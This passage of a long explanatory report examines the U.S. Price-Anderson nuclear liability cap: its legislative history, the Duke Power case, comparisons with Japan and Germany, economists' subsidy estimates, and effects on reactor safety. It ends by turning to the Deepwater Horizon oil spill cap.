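In 1957, taxpayers backed most of the cover for commercial reactors too. Private insurers offered $60 million, and Congress added a federal indemnity of $500 million, both to secure money for victims and to encourage private investment. The resulting liability cap of $560 million equals about $5 billion in 2019 prices.

Congress then moved the cost to the industry in stages. From 1965, every dollar of private cover above $60 million reduced the federal indemnity by a dollar. In 1975, Congress created the retrospective premiums, at first between $2 million and $5 million per reactor. When the 80th large reactor received its license in November 1982, the two private layers, $5 million from each reactor and the $160 million of insurance required at the time of Three Mile Island, matched the old $560 million cap. This effectively ended the federal indemnity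 for large reactors and allowed the cap to grow with the pool.

The largest increase came in 1988, when Congress raised the maximum premium to $63 million and tied it to inflation. By 2005 it had reached $95.8 million. At that rate, 103 reactors provided about $10.7 billion in coverage, including the surcharge and the private insurance, according to *Senate Report 109-99*. The pool has since lost eight reactors, but higher premiums have more than made up for the loss.

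The 1957 arrangement still applies to reactors with less than 100 megawatts of electric capacity. Their owners pay nothing into the pool and need between $4.5 million and $74 million of insurance, and the government covers further claims up to the old $560 million limit. The standard fee for this indemnity is $30 a year per thousand kilowatts of heat output, or $6,000 for a reactor that produces 200 megawatts of heat. Several planned reactors are small enough to qualify, including an 80-megawatt design that X-energy hopes to build in Texas, so federal money may again cover accident claims for new commercial reactors.

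Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021) reports that in 2021 the NRC recommended renewing the Act for ten years instead of the usual twenty, mainly because companies were starting to deploy new reactor designs. In 2024, Congress extended it for forty years instead. The NRC can now bring new reactors into the system until December 31, 2065, and reactors already in the system keep its protection for as long as they operate.

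## Could nuclear power have started or continued without the cap?

The Price-Anderson Act combined a liability cap with insurance, federal money and protection for suppliers. Companies have told Congress since the 1950s that they would not build reactors without this kind of help. There is good evidence that they needed some of this help, but weaker evidence that they needed the cap itself.

### What the companies told Congress

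Before 1954, the federal government owned every American reactor and bore the risk of accidents. When Congress considered allowing private ownership, Francis McCune of the reactor manufacturer General Electric warned that an accident could do more damage than any contractor or insurer could pay for. He wanted companies to buy whatever insurance the market offered and the government to cover losses above that. According to *The Structure of Atomic Regulation*, a history of how the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) came to license reactors, Congress put the problem off because the first private reactor was still years away.

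Companies disagreed about how serious the lack of insurance was. In 1955 Hudson Searing, the president of the New York utility Consolidated Edison, told Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that his company was large enough to take substantial risks and that a lack of insurance would not delay its reactor, though it might deter smaller companies. General Electric asked for prompt legislation, while Westinghouse and Detroit Edison were willing to let insurers study the matter further. In January 1956 a panel appointed by the committee concluded that at least two or three years remained before a lack of insurance could hold up any substantial private project. It called a federal insurance program a threat to private atomic enterprise and a last resort.

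By March the companies had hardened their position. At a closed seminar with the committee, Searing said that Consolidated Edison would build its reactor but would not load the fuel until someone solved the insurance problem. Other utilities said they would not even start construction. Utilities and manufacturers argued that only complete indemnity would be enough, because nobody could calculate the largest possible loss.

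In October 1955, insurers expected to provide about $25 million of liability cover per nuclear plant. By May 1956, they had formed three pools and hoped to provide a combined $60 million to $65 million. No other American industry had been able to buy more than $15 million.

### How much damage an accident could do

The AEC's estimates of the damage rose quickly. In May 1956 one of its commissioners, Willard Libby, put the property damage at $50 million to $200 million if a reactor producing 100 megawatts of heat released all its radioactive material. A month later the agency gave Congress a range of $180 million to $900 million for a plant producing 200 megawatts of electricity. Commonwealth Edison was planning a plant of that size at Dresden, Illinois, and Consolidated Edison was planning a larger one.

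In March 1957 the AEC published a study by Brookhaven National Laboratory, known as WASH-740. Its worst case was an accident at a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat, about 30 miles from a large city. The scientists estimated it could kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and do $7 billion of property damage. They had no reliable way to calculate how likely such an accident was. The experts they consulted guessed that the yearly chance of a major accident at a large reactor was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion.

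The Joint Committee returned to the subject that same month in hearings published as *Governmental Indemnity and Reactor Safety* (1957). Congress then passed the Act with a cap of $560 million. WASH-740 made the companies' fear of ruin easier to believe, but by its worst-case estimate the cap would have covered only 8% of the property damage, with nothing left for the dead and injured.

The shortage of insurance is well documented because the insurers stated how much they would provide. What the companies would have done without help is less certain, because Congress never tested their statements. They stood to gain from a law that paid for their accidents, and a company that expects such help has a reason to say it needs it. The first two bills to relieve the companies of liability reached Congress in early March 1956, shortly before the seminar at which Searing changed his position. Chet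 Holifield, a member of the committee, had already complained that industrial groups had campaigned for private ownership and then become "a little coy" about investing.

The AEC did not test the claim either. In January 1956, its staff advised that the decision should depend on whether the industry would go ahead without federal cover. When the staff presented a bill that spring, the agency's general counsel said they had drafted it on the assumption that the commissioners thought such cover necessary, according to the meeting's minutes. The staff did not claim to have established that it was necessary.

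Still, the companies' reluctance was plausible. The first reactors were experimental and their profits were uncertain, so a utility had little to gain by risking its other assets on one. But even if every private company had refused, nuclear power could have started under public ownership. Several members of the Joint Committee wanted a larger reactor program even if the government had to build the plants. The Act may therefore have had more effect on who built the first reactors than on whether they were built.

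### Why Congress added a cap

McCune had asked for cover, and complete indemnity would have given the companies all the protection they wanted without limiting what victims could claim. The AEC proposed this in a bill that would have made the government pay every claim above the private insurance. The agency's staff argued that nobody could choose a realistic limit and that any limit might be too low to compensate victims fully.

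Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee and had once run an insurance agency, doubted that Congress would sign a "blank check". He proposed a federal indemnity of $500 million and a cap on the companies' liability equal to that sum plus their private insurance. The committee's staff director, James Ramey, had suggested $500 million because it was halfway between zero and a billion. Anderson warned that the industry might get nothing if it rejected the figure. Representative Sterling Cole took a third approach, initially proposing to cap liability at twice the cost of building the plant, without federal money.

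The table compares these proposals for an accident that does $1 billion of damage at a plant that cost $50 million to build and has $60 million of private insurance.

| Proposal | Insurers pay | Companies pay | Taxpayers pay | Victims bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new law | $60 million | The rest, until their money runs out | Nothing | Whatever the companies cannot pay |
| Cole's first bill | $60 million | $40 million | Nothing | $900 million |
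| AEC bill | $60 million | Nothing | $940 million | Nothing |
| Anderson's bill | $60 million | Nothing | $500 million | $440 million, unless Congress pays more |

For the companies, the AEC's bill and Anderson's were almost the same. Under both, they would owe nothing beyond their insurance, so neither bill gave them a financial reason to prevent damage exceeding that coverage. The bills differed in how they divided the remaining losses between victims and taxpayers. The cap was necessary only for political reasons, because Congress wanted to limit what the government would pay, and without a cap the companies would have had to pay the rest.

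Congress could also have promised the $500 million and left the companies liable for anything more. The companies said this would not be enough. No one can know whether they would have refused to build over a remote chance of damage above $560 million, because Congress never offered them that choice.

### The Duke Power case

Two decades later, the claim that companies needed the cap became central to a constitutional case, *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978). Duke Power was building the McGuire plant in North Carolina and the Catawba plant in South Carolina. Two local organizations and 40 nearby residents had sued the company and the NRC in 1973. They argued that the cap deprived them of property without due process and that an accident would take their property without assured compensation.

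The plaintiffs first had to show standing, meaning that the law was injuring them in a way a court could remedy. No accident had happened, so they pointed to the plants' ordinary operation, which would heat two nearby lakes. The trial judge held four days of hearings and found a "substantial likelihood" that Duke could not finish and run the plants without the Act. If a court struck down the Act, then, the plants would probably never operate and the lakes would not be heated. Chief Justice Burger, writing for the Supreme Court, accepted that this gave the plaintiffs standing.

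To challenge the cap, the plaintiffs had to prove that the plants depended on it, but that proof also helped to justify the law. The trial judge had struck the law down because $560 million bore no rational relation to the possible losses, because the cap encouraged carelessness, and because victims received nothing in exchange for the claims they lost. Burger rejected all three arguments. He treated the cap as an ordinary economic regulation, which a court must uphold unless the challengers show that Congress acted arbitrarily and irrationally. He reasoned that limiting liability was a rational way to attract private companies, and that any figure would be somewhat arbitrary when nobody knew the size of the risk. In exchange for their claims above the cap, victims got an assured fund, a waiver of some of the companies' legal defenses, and Congress's promise to act if the fund fell short.

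Burger answered the objection about carelessness by saying that the cap did not change the licensing rules and that a utility would suffer perhaps the largest financial loss in an accident. Such losses give an owner a reason to take care, as the earlier example of a company with its own reactor at risk showed, but they do not replace liability for harm to everyone else.

All the justices voted to overturn the trial judge's decision, but not all ruled on the cap. Justice Stewart would have dismissed the case because he saw no connection between the temperature of a lake and compensation for a nuclear accident. Justices Rehnquist and Stevens thought the trial court lacked jurisdiction. The subtitle of *Judges as Statesmen* (1978), in the legal journal ELR, likewise describes the Court as jumping "standing hurdles" to uphold the Act.

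The decision is weaker evidence that the cap was necessary than it may seem. The trial judge relied largely on what industry officials had told Congress in 1956–57 and 1975, and on testimony from a Duke vice president. His finding repeated the companies' own predictions and concerned two plants already under construction. The Supreme Court then asked only whether Congress could rationally have believed that a cap would help. Burger also declined to decide whether the government would have built reactors if companies had not, writing that private companies were in fact running the plants.

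### Countries without a cap

Other countries have come closer to testing whether companies will run reactors without a cap. The Energy Contractors Price-Anderson Group's *Response to U.S. Department of Energy Notice of Inquiry* (2021), a submission by American nuclear contractors, lists Germany, Japan, Switzerland and Finland as countries with unlimited liability.

Japan is the strongest counterexample to the claim that nuclear power needed a cap. Its 1961 compensation law makes the operator alone liable, without limit, and by early 2011 Japanese utilities had 54 reactors, nearly all of them built under that law. However, the operators had state backing. They had to hold ¥120 billion of financial cover for a large site, then about $1.5 billion, and they paid the government for an indemnity against earthquakes and other causes that private insurers excluded. If damages exceeded the required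 cover, the law provided for government aid, subject to parliament's approval. One of the law's stated aims was the sound development of the nuclear industry, so an operator could reasonably expect to be rescued, as the operator of Fukushima was in 2011.

The prospect of rescue affects precaution differently from a cap. The Japanese operator still owed the full damages, and its shares lost most of their value. Under the American cap, a company that had paid its premiums would owe victims nothing more.

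Germany removed its cap in 1985, when all its commercial reactors were running or under construction. Its experience therefore shows that companies will keep operating existing plants under unlimited liability, but not that they will build new ones. From 2002 the law required €2.5 billion of cover for a large plant. Insurers supplied about a tenth of it, and the large energy companies that owned the plants guaranteed the rest for one another. The federal government promised to fill certain gaps in that cover.

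Both countries protected suppliers by channeling liability to the operator. This addresses much of the worry General Electric raised in 1954, since a manufacturer that victims cannot sue does not need a cap on their claims. The two countries show that private companies can run a large nuclear industry without a statutory cap if the law requires insurance, shields suppliers and leaves the state to deal with the worst accidents. Their experience leaves open whether companies would do so with no state support.

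### Did the need outlast the first reactors?

Several people in the 1950s expected the nuclear industry to need government protection only temporarily. Earle Mills, the president of the equipment maker Foster Wheeler, told the Joint Committee that the protection should last until experience brought the risks down to "reasonable commercial dimensions". The insurers expected to offer more coverage as they learned about the hazards, and Congress gave the original Act a term of only ten years.

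Private insurance has not quite kept up with inflation. Insurers provide $500 million per site today, while the $60 million available in 1957 was worth about $540 million in 2019 money. The industry pool has grown, however, and in 1982 it ended the need for federal money at large reactors, but Congress kept the cap.

Companies have repeated the 1956 warning at each renewal. *The Price-Anderson Act*, a 1998 report for the NRC by Bailey, Blake and colleagues, concluded from companies' own statements that utilities and suppliers would probably not take part in the industry without some limit on liability. In 2021 the contractors' group told the Department of Energy that its members would be "extremely reluctant" to do nuclear work without indemnity and a cap. It added that removing the protection could leave the department with less competent, judgment-proof contractors. That danger is real,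 but indemnity without a cap would prevent it.

The group also argued that private insurance would have cost the department more. The department had paid about $453 million in two large settlements, in 1989 and 2017, and the group calculated that private insurance over the 28 years between them would have cost between $840 million and $3.36 billion. But no catastrophe occurred in that period, so the comparison does not measure the value of protection against one. It also concerns who should provide the cover, and is not a reason to limit victims' claims.

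In *2021 Report to Congress on the Price-Anderson Act*, Doane (2021), the NRC's executive director, argued for renewing the Act because it had made large sums available to victims, opened the industry to private companies, and run for more than 60 years at minimal cost to taxpayers. She recommended the same terms for new and existing reactors. The low cost to taxpayers is partly due to luck, since no American accident has come near the cap.

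The Department of Energy defended the indemnity for its own contractors and added an argument about exports. The United States belongs to the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage, a treaty under which member countries contribute to a shared fund after an accident. Membership gives American exporters consistent liability rules abroad. To stay in the treaty without rewriting its liability law, the United States must keep certain parts of the Act, including at least about $1.4 billion of cover for an accident at a civilian power plant. By the department's account, this amount is a minimum, so it supports keeping a large fund but not capping what victims can claim beyond it.

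Critics reply that a mature industry should pay for its own risk. Companies now have decades of operating experience, and private insurance and the industry pool already provide $16.3 billion. Congress could keep the insurance, the pool and the protection for suppliers, and make only the operator liable for the rest. An operator whose main asset is one reactor would have little left to lose after an accident destroyed it, so unlimited liability would add little to its risk and should not drive it out of the industry. A large utility with many other assets would have more to lose, and might respond by moving each reactor into a separate company. In that case, ending the cap would not close many plants, but victims would receive little more unless Congress also required operators to hold more coverage.

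The threat to leave the industry is also weaker at renewals than it was in 1957. As the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works explained in *Price-Anderson Amendments Act of 2005* (2005), only new reactors would have gone without protection if Congress had not renewed the Act. The authority to cover new commercial reactors had lapsed from the end of 2003 until Congress restored it in August 2005, but this is weak evidence either way because no company was then ready to build a reactor.

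### The renewal to 2065

The 2024 renewal makes it harder to test whether nuclear power needs the cap. Companies that planned reactors in 2025 and 2026 knew that the Act would cover new plants until the end of 2065, so their decisions cannot show what they would have done without the cap.

The projects do show that the need for a cap varies. The three closed reactors that their owners plan to restart have long operating records. The owner of one, the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, has a 20-year contract to sell its power to Microsoft. Such an owner could pay for its risk much more easily than the utilities of 1957, which had no operating experience and uncertain profits.

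Insurers have little experience with new reactor designs, much as they had little with any reactor in 1957. Developers of these designs could also pay less than the owners of older plants. X-energy's planned Texas plant would have four 80-megawatt reactors, and the pool's exemption for small reactors applies even when several stand on one site. Doane warned that such a plant might need to carry much less cover than a single large reactor with similar output, and suggested that the NRC could correct this through its own rules. Inexperience may justify public help for the first few plants of a new type, but it does not justify the same cap for plants that open in the 2050s, after decades of experience with these designs.

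## How large is the nuclear subsidy, and has it made reactors less safe?

Reactor owners pay nothing for the protection that the liability cap gives them, so it has no market price. Economists' estimates of its value range from about $3,000 to $60 million per reactor per year. Part of that gap comes from mistakes in the calculations, and the rest from guesses about accidents that have never happened. It is even harder to establish whether the cap has made reactors less safe, because owners have also faced federal safety rules.

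### Inferring the subsidy from insurance premiums

Dubin and Rothwell (1990) made the first formal estimate in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*. They measured the subsidy as the expected harm above the cap, the simple formula discussed earlier. No American accident had come close to the cap, so they could not calculate that harm from past accidents. They fitted a curve to two facts, one about ordinary insurance claims and one about the worst possible accident. Horst sets out the steps, with amounts in 1985 prices.

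The first fact was that in 1984 owners paid an average of $400,000 a year for insurance against offsite damage between $1 million and $160 million. Dubin and Rothwell assumed that 30% of this went to the insurers' costs and profit, which left $280,000 a year in expected claims. The second was the NRC's 1985 estimate that each reactor had a 0.00008% chance per year, or 1 in 1.25 million, of a worst-case accident with $10 billion of offsite property damage.

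They then chose a formula, known as the log-logistic distribution, for the chance that a reactor does more than L million dollars of damage in a year:

P(damage > L) = 1 / (1 + e^a · L^b)

Raising a makes accidents of every size rarer, and raising b makes their probability fall faster as the damage grows. The two facts are enough to determine a and b.

Once a and b are known, the curve gives the chance that damage will pass any given amount. Adding up those chances from the cap to the worst case gives the expected excess loss:

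Subsidy = ∫ P(damage > L) dL, from L = cap to L = worst case

For example, if damage has a 1 in 35,000 chance of exceeding $560 million, the next dollar of damage adds 1/35,000 of a dollar to the yearly subsidy.

Dubin and Rothwell estimated the subsidy at $60 million per reactor per year before 1982, when the cap was $560 million. Their estimate for the years after 1988 was $22 million, because Congress had raised the cap to about $7 billion and less of the harm from an accident would exceed it.

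A rough check shows that the first figure cannot be right. Any accident that does more than $560 million of damage also uses up the $160 million policy, so if insurers expected to pay $280,000 a year, the annual chance of such an accident was at most 0.175%. Even if every such accident did the full $10 billion of damage, the expected harm above the cap would be $16.5 million a year.

In a comment published under the same title, Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) found that Dubin and Rothwell had misinterpreted the insurance contracts. Under their corrected reading, insurers pay the full cost of an accident up to $160 million and the first $160 million of a larger one. The premium is one of only two facts that determine the curve, so a mistake about what it covers changes every estimate above the cap. The correction reduced the estimated subsidy to $13.3 million a year before 1988 and $2.3 million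 afterward, which means the original figures were between four and ten times too high.

Horst later found another mistake in both papers. They calculated expected losses from a probability density, which describes how likely damage is to fall near each amount, but left out a factor of b/L. For a $1 billion accident this factor is only about 0.001, so leaving it out gave far too much weight to large losses. With the factor restored, the same two facts imply a subsidy of $33,000 a year before 1988 and $3,000 afterward.

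The corrected curve implies a 6.8% chance each year that a given reactor will do more than $1 million of damage outside the plant. At that rate, a hundred reactors would have about seven such accidents a year, far more than the industry has had. Horst therefore tried other versions, including one that set the yearly chance of an accident at 0.057%, close to an estimate based on insurance prices. He also tried a much larger worst case.

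| Estimate | Assumed worst case | Subsidy with the $560 million cap ($ million per reactor a year) | Subsidy after the 1988 increase ($ million per reactor a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell | $10 billion | 60 | 22 |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes | $10 billion | 13.3 | 2.3 |
| Horst, missing factor restored | $10 billion | 0.033 | 0.003 |
| Horst, 0.057% chance of an accident | $10 billion | 0.239 | 0.003 |
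| Horst, revised insurance terms | $500 billion | 1.158 | 0.959 |
| Horst, 0.057% chance of an accident | $500 billion | 5.110 | 3.242 |

### Why the answer depends on the worst accidents

The $10 billion worst case covered only property. In the early 1960s, a study for the Atomic Energy Commission put the damage from the worst accident at $40.5 billion. This included $17 billion of property damage, 45,000 deaths at $300,000 each in lost earnings, and 100,000 severe injuries at $100,000 each. The estimate left out illnesses that would develop years later and the cost of moving people away.

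Horst arbitrarily set the worst-case damage at $500 billion to test how much the worst case mattered. He kept the NRC's probability of 1 in 1.25 million, although the agency had given it for a much smaller accident. With the accident chance set at 0.057%, the larger worst case raised the post-1988 subsidy about a thousandfold, from $3,000 to $3.2 million. The 1988 cap was already close to $10 billion, so little of the harm in the smaller worst case exceeded it.

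The subsidy estimate also depends on the choice of curve. In the version with revised insurance terms and a $500 billion worst case, the fitted value of b is 0.70. When b is 1 or less, the chance of an accident falls so slowly as damage grows that the expected loss has no upper limit, so the subsidy is finite only because the calculation stops at $500 billion. Extending the same curve to $1 trillion would raise the pre-1988 figure from $1.16 million to about $1.47 million a year.

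Anthony Heyes, one of the two economists who corrected the original estimate, wrote in the magazine Regulation (2002) that both sets of figures, including his own, were "at best, unreliable and, at worst, deeply flawed." The method assumes that someone at the insurance company knows the true risk and sets the premium accordingly, and Heyes argued that no such person exists. The insurers' own account supports him. In the NRC's 2021 report to Congress, Bailey and colleagues explain that insurers cannot calculate nuclear premiums from past losses and have to rely on judgment. By the end of 2018, the insurers had received claims for 243 alleged incidents and paid about $522 million in losses and expenses, but none of these incidents was a catastrophe, so the claims did not show what one would cost.

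Geoffrey Rothwell also came to doubt the method. He returned to the subject in *Does the US Subsidize Nuclear Power Insurance?* (2002), and Heyes quotes him as saying that the results "depend crucially on assumptions." In a Canadian case over a similar cap in the 1990s, the economist Ralph Winter had cited the $22 million figure and told the court that it equaled roughly half the capital cost of a reactor.

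### Is it a subsidy at all?

Taxpayers have never paid for an accident at a large commercial reactor, so the cap has not been a direct subsidy from the Treasury. In 1992, Benjamin Zycher argued that it would become a subsidy only if an accident exceeded the limit. Heyes replied that if the government paid for his car insurance, he would be better off whether or not he crashed. Heyes has the better argument, because a reactor owner that does not have to insure against the largest losses saves money every year. The NRC concluded in 1983 that the limits were significant enough to count as a subsidy, though it did not try to calculate the amount. A 1992 Department of Energy analysis also considered them a subsidy.

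Critics of nuclear power have published much higher figures. *Nuclear Power* (Koplow 2011), written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, estimates subsidies for security and risk management at 0.10 to 2.50 cents per kilowatt-hour. For a 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs 90% of the time, that is $8 million to $197 million a year. The range is wide partly because Koplow treats the value of the cap as uncertain. The category also covers plant security, regulatory oversight and the spread of nuclear weapons, so neither figure is an estimate of the cap alone.

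Heyes guessed in *Regulation* that the cap was worth between 0.5 and 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, and wrote that his earlier work implied 2 or 3 cents. But that work's estimate of $2.3 million a year comes to only about 0.03 cents per kilowatt-hour when spread over the same reactor's output.

The lowest estimates are also hard to reconcile with what the companies told Congress. If full insurance cost an extra $33,000 or even $5 million a year, most owners would presumably buy it and not need a cap. Horst accepts that, on his figures, the Act should make little difference if insurance markets work perfectly. But nobody offers reactor owners unlimited cover. An insurer would have to hold enough capital to cover a loss of tens of billions of dollars, and would charge far more than the average yearly claim. The subsidy estimates measure only the expected harm that owners leave to other people,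 and transferring that risk to a willing insurer could cost many times more.

### The cap and the cost of a severe accident

The reactor owners' damage estimates for the most severe accidents, which Bailey and colleagues took from license renewal applications, range from $6.05 billion to $56.8 billion. Today's cap of $16.3 billion would cover all of the lowest estimate but only 29% of the highest, leaving $40.5 billion above the cap. An international treaty fund could provide up to about $57 million more, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or 0.1% of the highest estimate.

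The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan was much more expensive. The NRC's 2021 report puts the damage at more than $200 billion in 2011 prices, which seems to be a broader measure than the $90 billion of damage to the public mentioned earlier. The American cap for a single accident would cover about 8% of the larger figure and 18% of the smaller one. If a court counted the three damaged reactors as three accidents, the combined cap of $47.8 billion would cover 24% and 53%.

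These figures allow a rough estimate of today's subsidy without using insurance premiums. The 2021 report gives a 5% chance of reactor core damage over ten years. If this refers to the whole American industry, as it seems to, the yearly chance is about 1 in 19,000 per reactor. If every accident with core damage did $56.8 billion of harm to the public, the expected excess loss would be about $2.2 million per reactor a year. With $200 billion of harm per accident, it would be $9.8 million.

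Both numbers are almost certainly too high, because most accidents that damage the core would do far less harm outside the plant. If only one in a hundred were as bad as assumed, the subsidy would be $22,000 or $98,000. No one knows the right fraction, so the calculation has the same weakness as the earlier ones. It does show that a subsidy of $60 million a year would require either a much higher chance of an accident or far more damage than at Fukushima.

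### Looking for an effect on safety

The cap could have a large effect on precaution even if the average subsidy is small, because it removes most of the owner's loss in the worst accidents. Its effect on reactor owners' actual behavior is hard to observe because large commercial reactors in the United States operate under both the cap and federal safety rules. Researchers have no uncapped American reactors to compare them with, and no study isolates the cap's effect from that of regulation.

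The 1988 amendments sharply raised the most that an owner could owe the pool, but a simple comparison of reactor safety before and after 1988 would not isolate the effect of that change. Congress raised the amount for every owner at once, during a decade in which the industry was also changing its equipment and training after the accident at Three Mile Island.

In a separate study that Horst describes, Dubin and Rothwell looked at how quickly owners took opportunities to improve safety. Owners of plants in highly populated areas moved no faster than others, even though an accident there would harm more people. This would happen if owners paid little attention to harm above the cap, but also if regulators set the same deadlines for everyone. Owners of unreliable plants did move faster, as one would expect if owners respond to their own losses.

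Winter's testimony in Canada addressed the argument that regulation leaves owners no room to cut corners. He cited an internal memo from Ontario Hydro, the public utility that ran the province's reactors. He read it as showing that the company had discretion over safety even under regulation and looked for alternatives to spending more on it. He concluded that the cap raised the chance of an accident, but he could not tell the court whether the increase was 13%, 35% or some other amount. One company's memo cannot establish the size of the increase, but it does make it less plausible that regulation had already settled every safety decision.

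### What Three Mile Island cost its owner

The accident at Three Mile Island was the worst at an American commercial reactor. Insurers paid $71 million, of which $42 million was compensation and $29 million was expenses. They advanced living expenses to families who had left the area and reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. They later settled a class action over local economic losses, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003.

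The damage to the plant was much more expensive. Cleaning up the reactor took about 12 years and cost $973 million, more than twice the estimate Horst cites and nearly 14 times what the insurers paid for claims and expenses. The company also lost the reactor and the income from it. A cap hardly matters for an accident of this kind, because the public's claims were far below it and the owner's own losses gave it a much stronger reason to prevent the accident than any damages it might owe.

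In a worse accident, the proportions reverse, and the owner's own loss gives it little reason to protect people once the core has melted.

Insurance also reduces an owner's loss from an accident. After Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission worried that an owner might be unable to pay for its own cleanup. It now requires at least $1.06 billion of insurance at each site for stabilizing and decontaminating a damaged reactor. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the only company that provides this insurance to American reactors, is a mutual insurer, owned by its customers. A careless owner can therefore pass some of its cleanup costs to other owners, unless the insurer detects the carelessness and charges more for it.

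Koplow points out that reactor owners can buy far more insurance for damage to their own plants and lost business than the industry says is available for harm to others. Claims by the public are harder to predict than repairs to one plant, but the comparison suggests that insurers could offer more than $500 million of liability cover if the law required owners to buy it.

### Insurers and other owners as inspectors

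American Nuclear Insurers, the pool of companies that writes the liability policies, inspects the plants it covers. When nuclear insurers assess a risk, they also consider the plant's size, the nearby population and property values, and the chance of an accident. In principle, this gives owners a financial reason to take precautions they would otherwise neglect.

Even a 20% discount on the average premium of $1.5 million per site would save an owner only $300,000 a year. The pool also pays no more than $500 million for an accident, whether the damage is $1 billion or $50 billion, so it has little financial reason to press for measures that would only make a catastrophe smaller.

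The pool's response to Fukushima fits this pattern. One member company left and the others followed the event closely, but the pool did not change its premiums or reserves because of the accident. It may have had good reasons, since the accident was not an insured loss and American plants differ from Japanese ones. Still, a plant owner would have seen no sign in its premium that the accident had changed the insurers' view of the risk.

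Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance makes an activity safer overall only if insurers' efforts to reduce accidents outweigh the moral hazard that insurance creates. Insurers can reduce accidents by inspecting their customers, setting prices according to risk, refusing cover and paying for safety research. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, and he applies the argument mainly to AI.

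Trout argues that this is most likely for catastrophes that harm people other than the firm's customers, because neither the market nor ordinary liability gives firms enough reason to prevent them. He favors a single specialized insurer, ideally a mutual, and a rule that channels liability to one party. The American nuclear system comes close to this design, with one liability pool and a mutual insurer for plant damage. The mutual also carried 27% of the liability pool's exposure in 2019, so reactor owners bear part of the cost of one another's accidents.

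Trout's framework explains why nuclear insurers might improve safety, but it does not measure whether they have. He cites critics who found insurers in other industries underpricing risks to win business, or rewarding customers for completing checklists. A nuclear pool without competitors has less reason to underprice. The small size of its policy is a more serious limitation, since others would bear most of the harm in a catastrophe.

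Some of the strongest private pressure on owners comes from outside the insurance contract. After Three Mile Island, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose teams visit plants and assess how well their owners run them. The political scientist Joseph Rees studied the institute in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), so titled because a serious accident at one plant could turn the public and the government against all the owners. The institute told chief executives how their plants compared, so the head of a badly run utility had to face colleagues whose businesses he was putting at risk. Rees found that this pressure worked partly because the NRC could act against a company that ignored its peers.

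Owners built this system while the cap was in force, so a cap does not prevent an industry from working seriously to improve safety. But the effort depended on conditions that many industries lack. The owners were few, they sold similar electricity in mostly separate markets, and any of them could lose its business because of another's mistake.

### Fukushima as a test of unlimited liability

The Fukushima accident suggests that removing a liability cap is not enough to secure proper care. The Tokyo Electric Power Company was liable without limit when a magnitude 9.0 earthquake and a 45-foot tsunami severely damaged its Fukushima plant on March 11, 2011. An accident alone does not prove that the operator was careless, but an investigation commissioned by Japan's parliament concluded in 2012 that the disaster was man-made and that the company could have foreseen it.

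The company had unlimited liability but could not pay for a disaster this large, which made it judgment-proof. The law required it to carry $1.5 billion of cover, less than 1% of the eventual damage. It could also expect the government to rescue it. Trout lists both problems among those that can make firms careless, along with people's tendency to be too optimistic about rare disasters.

The effects of liability and regulation are as hard to separate in this case as in the American evidence. The parliamentary investigation blamed the government and its regulators as well as the company, and stricter rules might have prevented the disaster whether or not the company's liability was capped. One accident also doesn't show that unlimited liability had no effect, because nobody knows how much less the company would have spent on safety under a cap.

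Without the cap, an American utility with $20 billion in assets could lose much more than the $166 million per reactor it would now owe to the pool, so ending the cap could make it more careful. But a Fukushima-sized accident would cost ten times what that utility owns. To give it a financial reason to prevent the whole loss, Congress would also have to require insurance or other security far beyond its assets, from a provider able to check how it runs its reactors.

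## Did the oil spill cap contribute to the Deepwater Horizon disaster?

On April 20, 2010, oil and gas escaped uncontrolled up a well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico. The resulting explosion killed 11 workers on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, and more than four million barrels of oil escaped before BP stopped the flow in July. At the time, federal law capped an offshore operator's liability for damages at $75 million. Some lawyers and economists argued that this cap had encouraged BP to take risks. There is little evidence that it affected any decision on the rig, but it may have given the whole industry less reason to prepare for a large spill.

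### What an offshore operator owed

Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, a year after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska. The Act makes the company that holds the drilling lease strictly liable for a spill. BP owned 65% of the Macondo well, and Anadarko and MOEX owned the rest. BP leased the rig from Transocean and hired Halliburton to cement the well. The Act excuses a leaseholder if an act of God, an act of war or an unconnected third party was the only cause of the spill. The third-party defense doesn't cover the leaseholder's own contractors, so BP could not escape liability by blaming Transocean or Halliburton.

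Under the Act, the operator owes all removal costs, which are the costs of containing the oil and cleaning it up. The $75 million cap applies only to damages, which are other people's losses. These include harm to natural resources and property, lost profits, lost tax revenue, extra public services, and the loss of fish and game that people depend on for food. They don't include injury or death, so other laws governed the claims of the dead workers' families.

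The cap was low even by the standards of 1990. *Liability and Compensation Issues Raised by the 2010 Gulf Oil Spill* (Ramseur 2011) puts the Exxon Valdez's natural resource damages at about $1 billion in 1990 prices, on top of $2 billion for the cleanup. Those damages were about 13 times the limit that Congress then set for offshore wells.

Gross negligence, willful misconduct or a breach of a federal safety rule removes the cap, though Ramseur notes that the breach must be a direct cause of the spill. The Coast Guard office that manages the federal spill fund warns that these limits are often unclear until long after the response to a spill, and that settling them may take a lawsuit.

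| Cost of a spill | Does the $75 million cap apply? |
|---|---|
| Stopping, containing and cleaning up the oil | No |
| Damages listed in the Act, such as lost profits and harm to wildlife | Yes, unless the operator's conduct removes it |
| Claims under state law | No, where state law applies |
| Federal civil and criminal penalties | No |
| The operator's own lost oil, equipment and reputation | No |

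The Act allows states to impose further liability. In *BP Gulf of Mexico Oil Spill*, an Energy Law Journal article, Griggs therefore argues that private claims under state law fell outside the cap. This exception mattered less than he expected, because in 2011 the federal judge overseeing the spill lawsuits ruled that federal maritime law displaced such claims.

The federal penalties could far exceed the cap. Griggs explains that a court can impose a civil penalty of $1,000 per barrel without proof of fault. One estimate he cites puts the spill at 4.4 million barrels, which would make the penalty $4.4 billion, almost 60 times the cap. The statutory maximum is three times as high if gross negligence caused the spill.

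### What BP and Transocean paid

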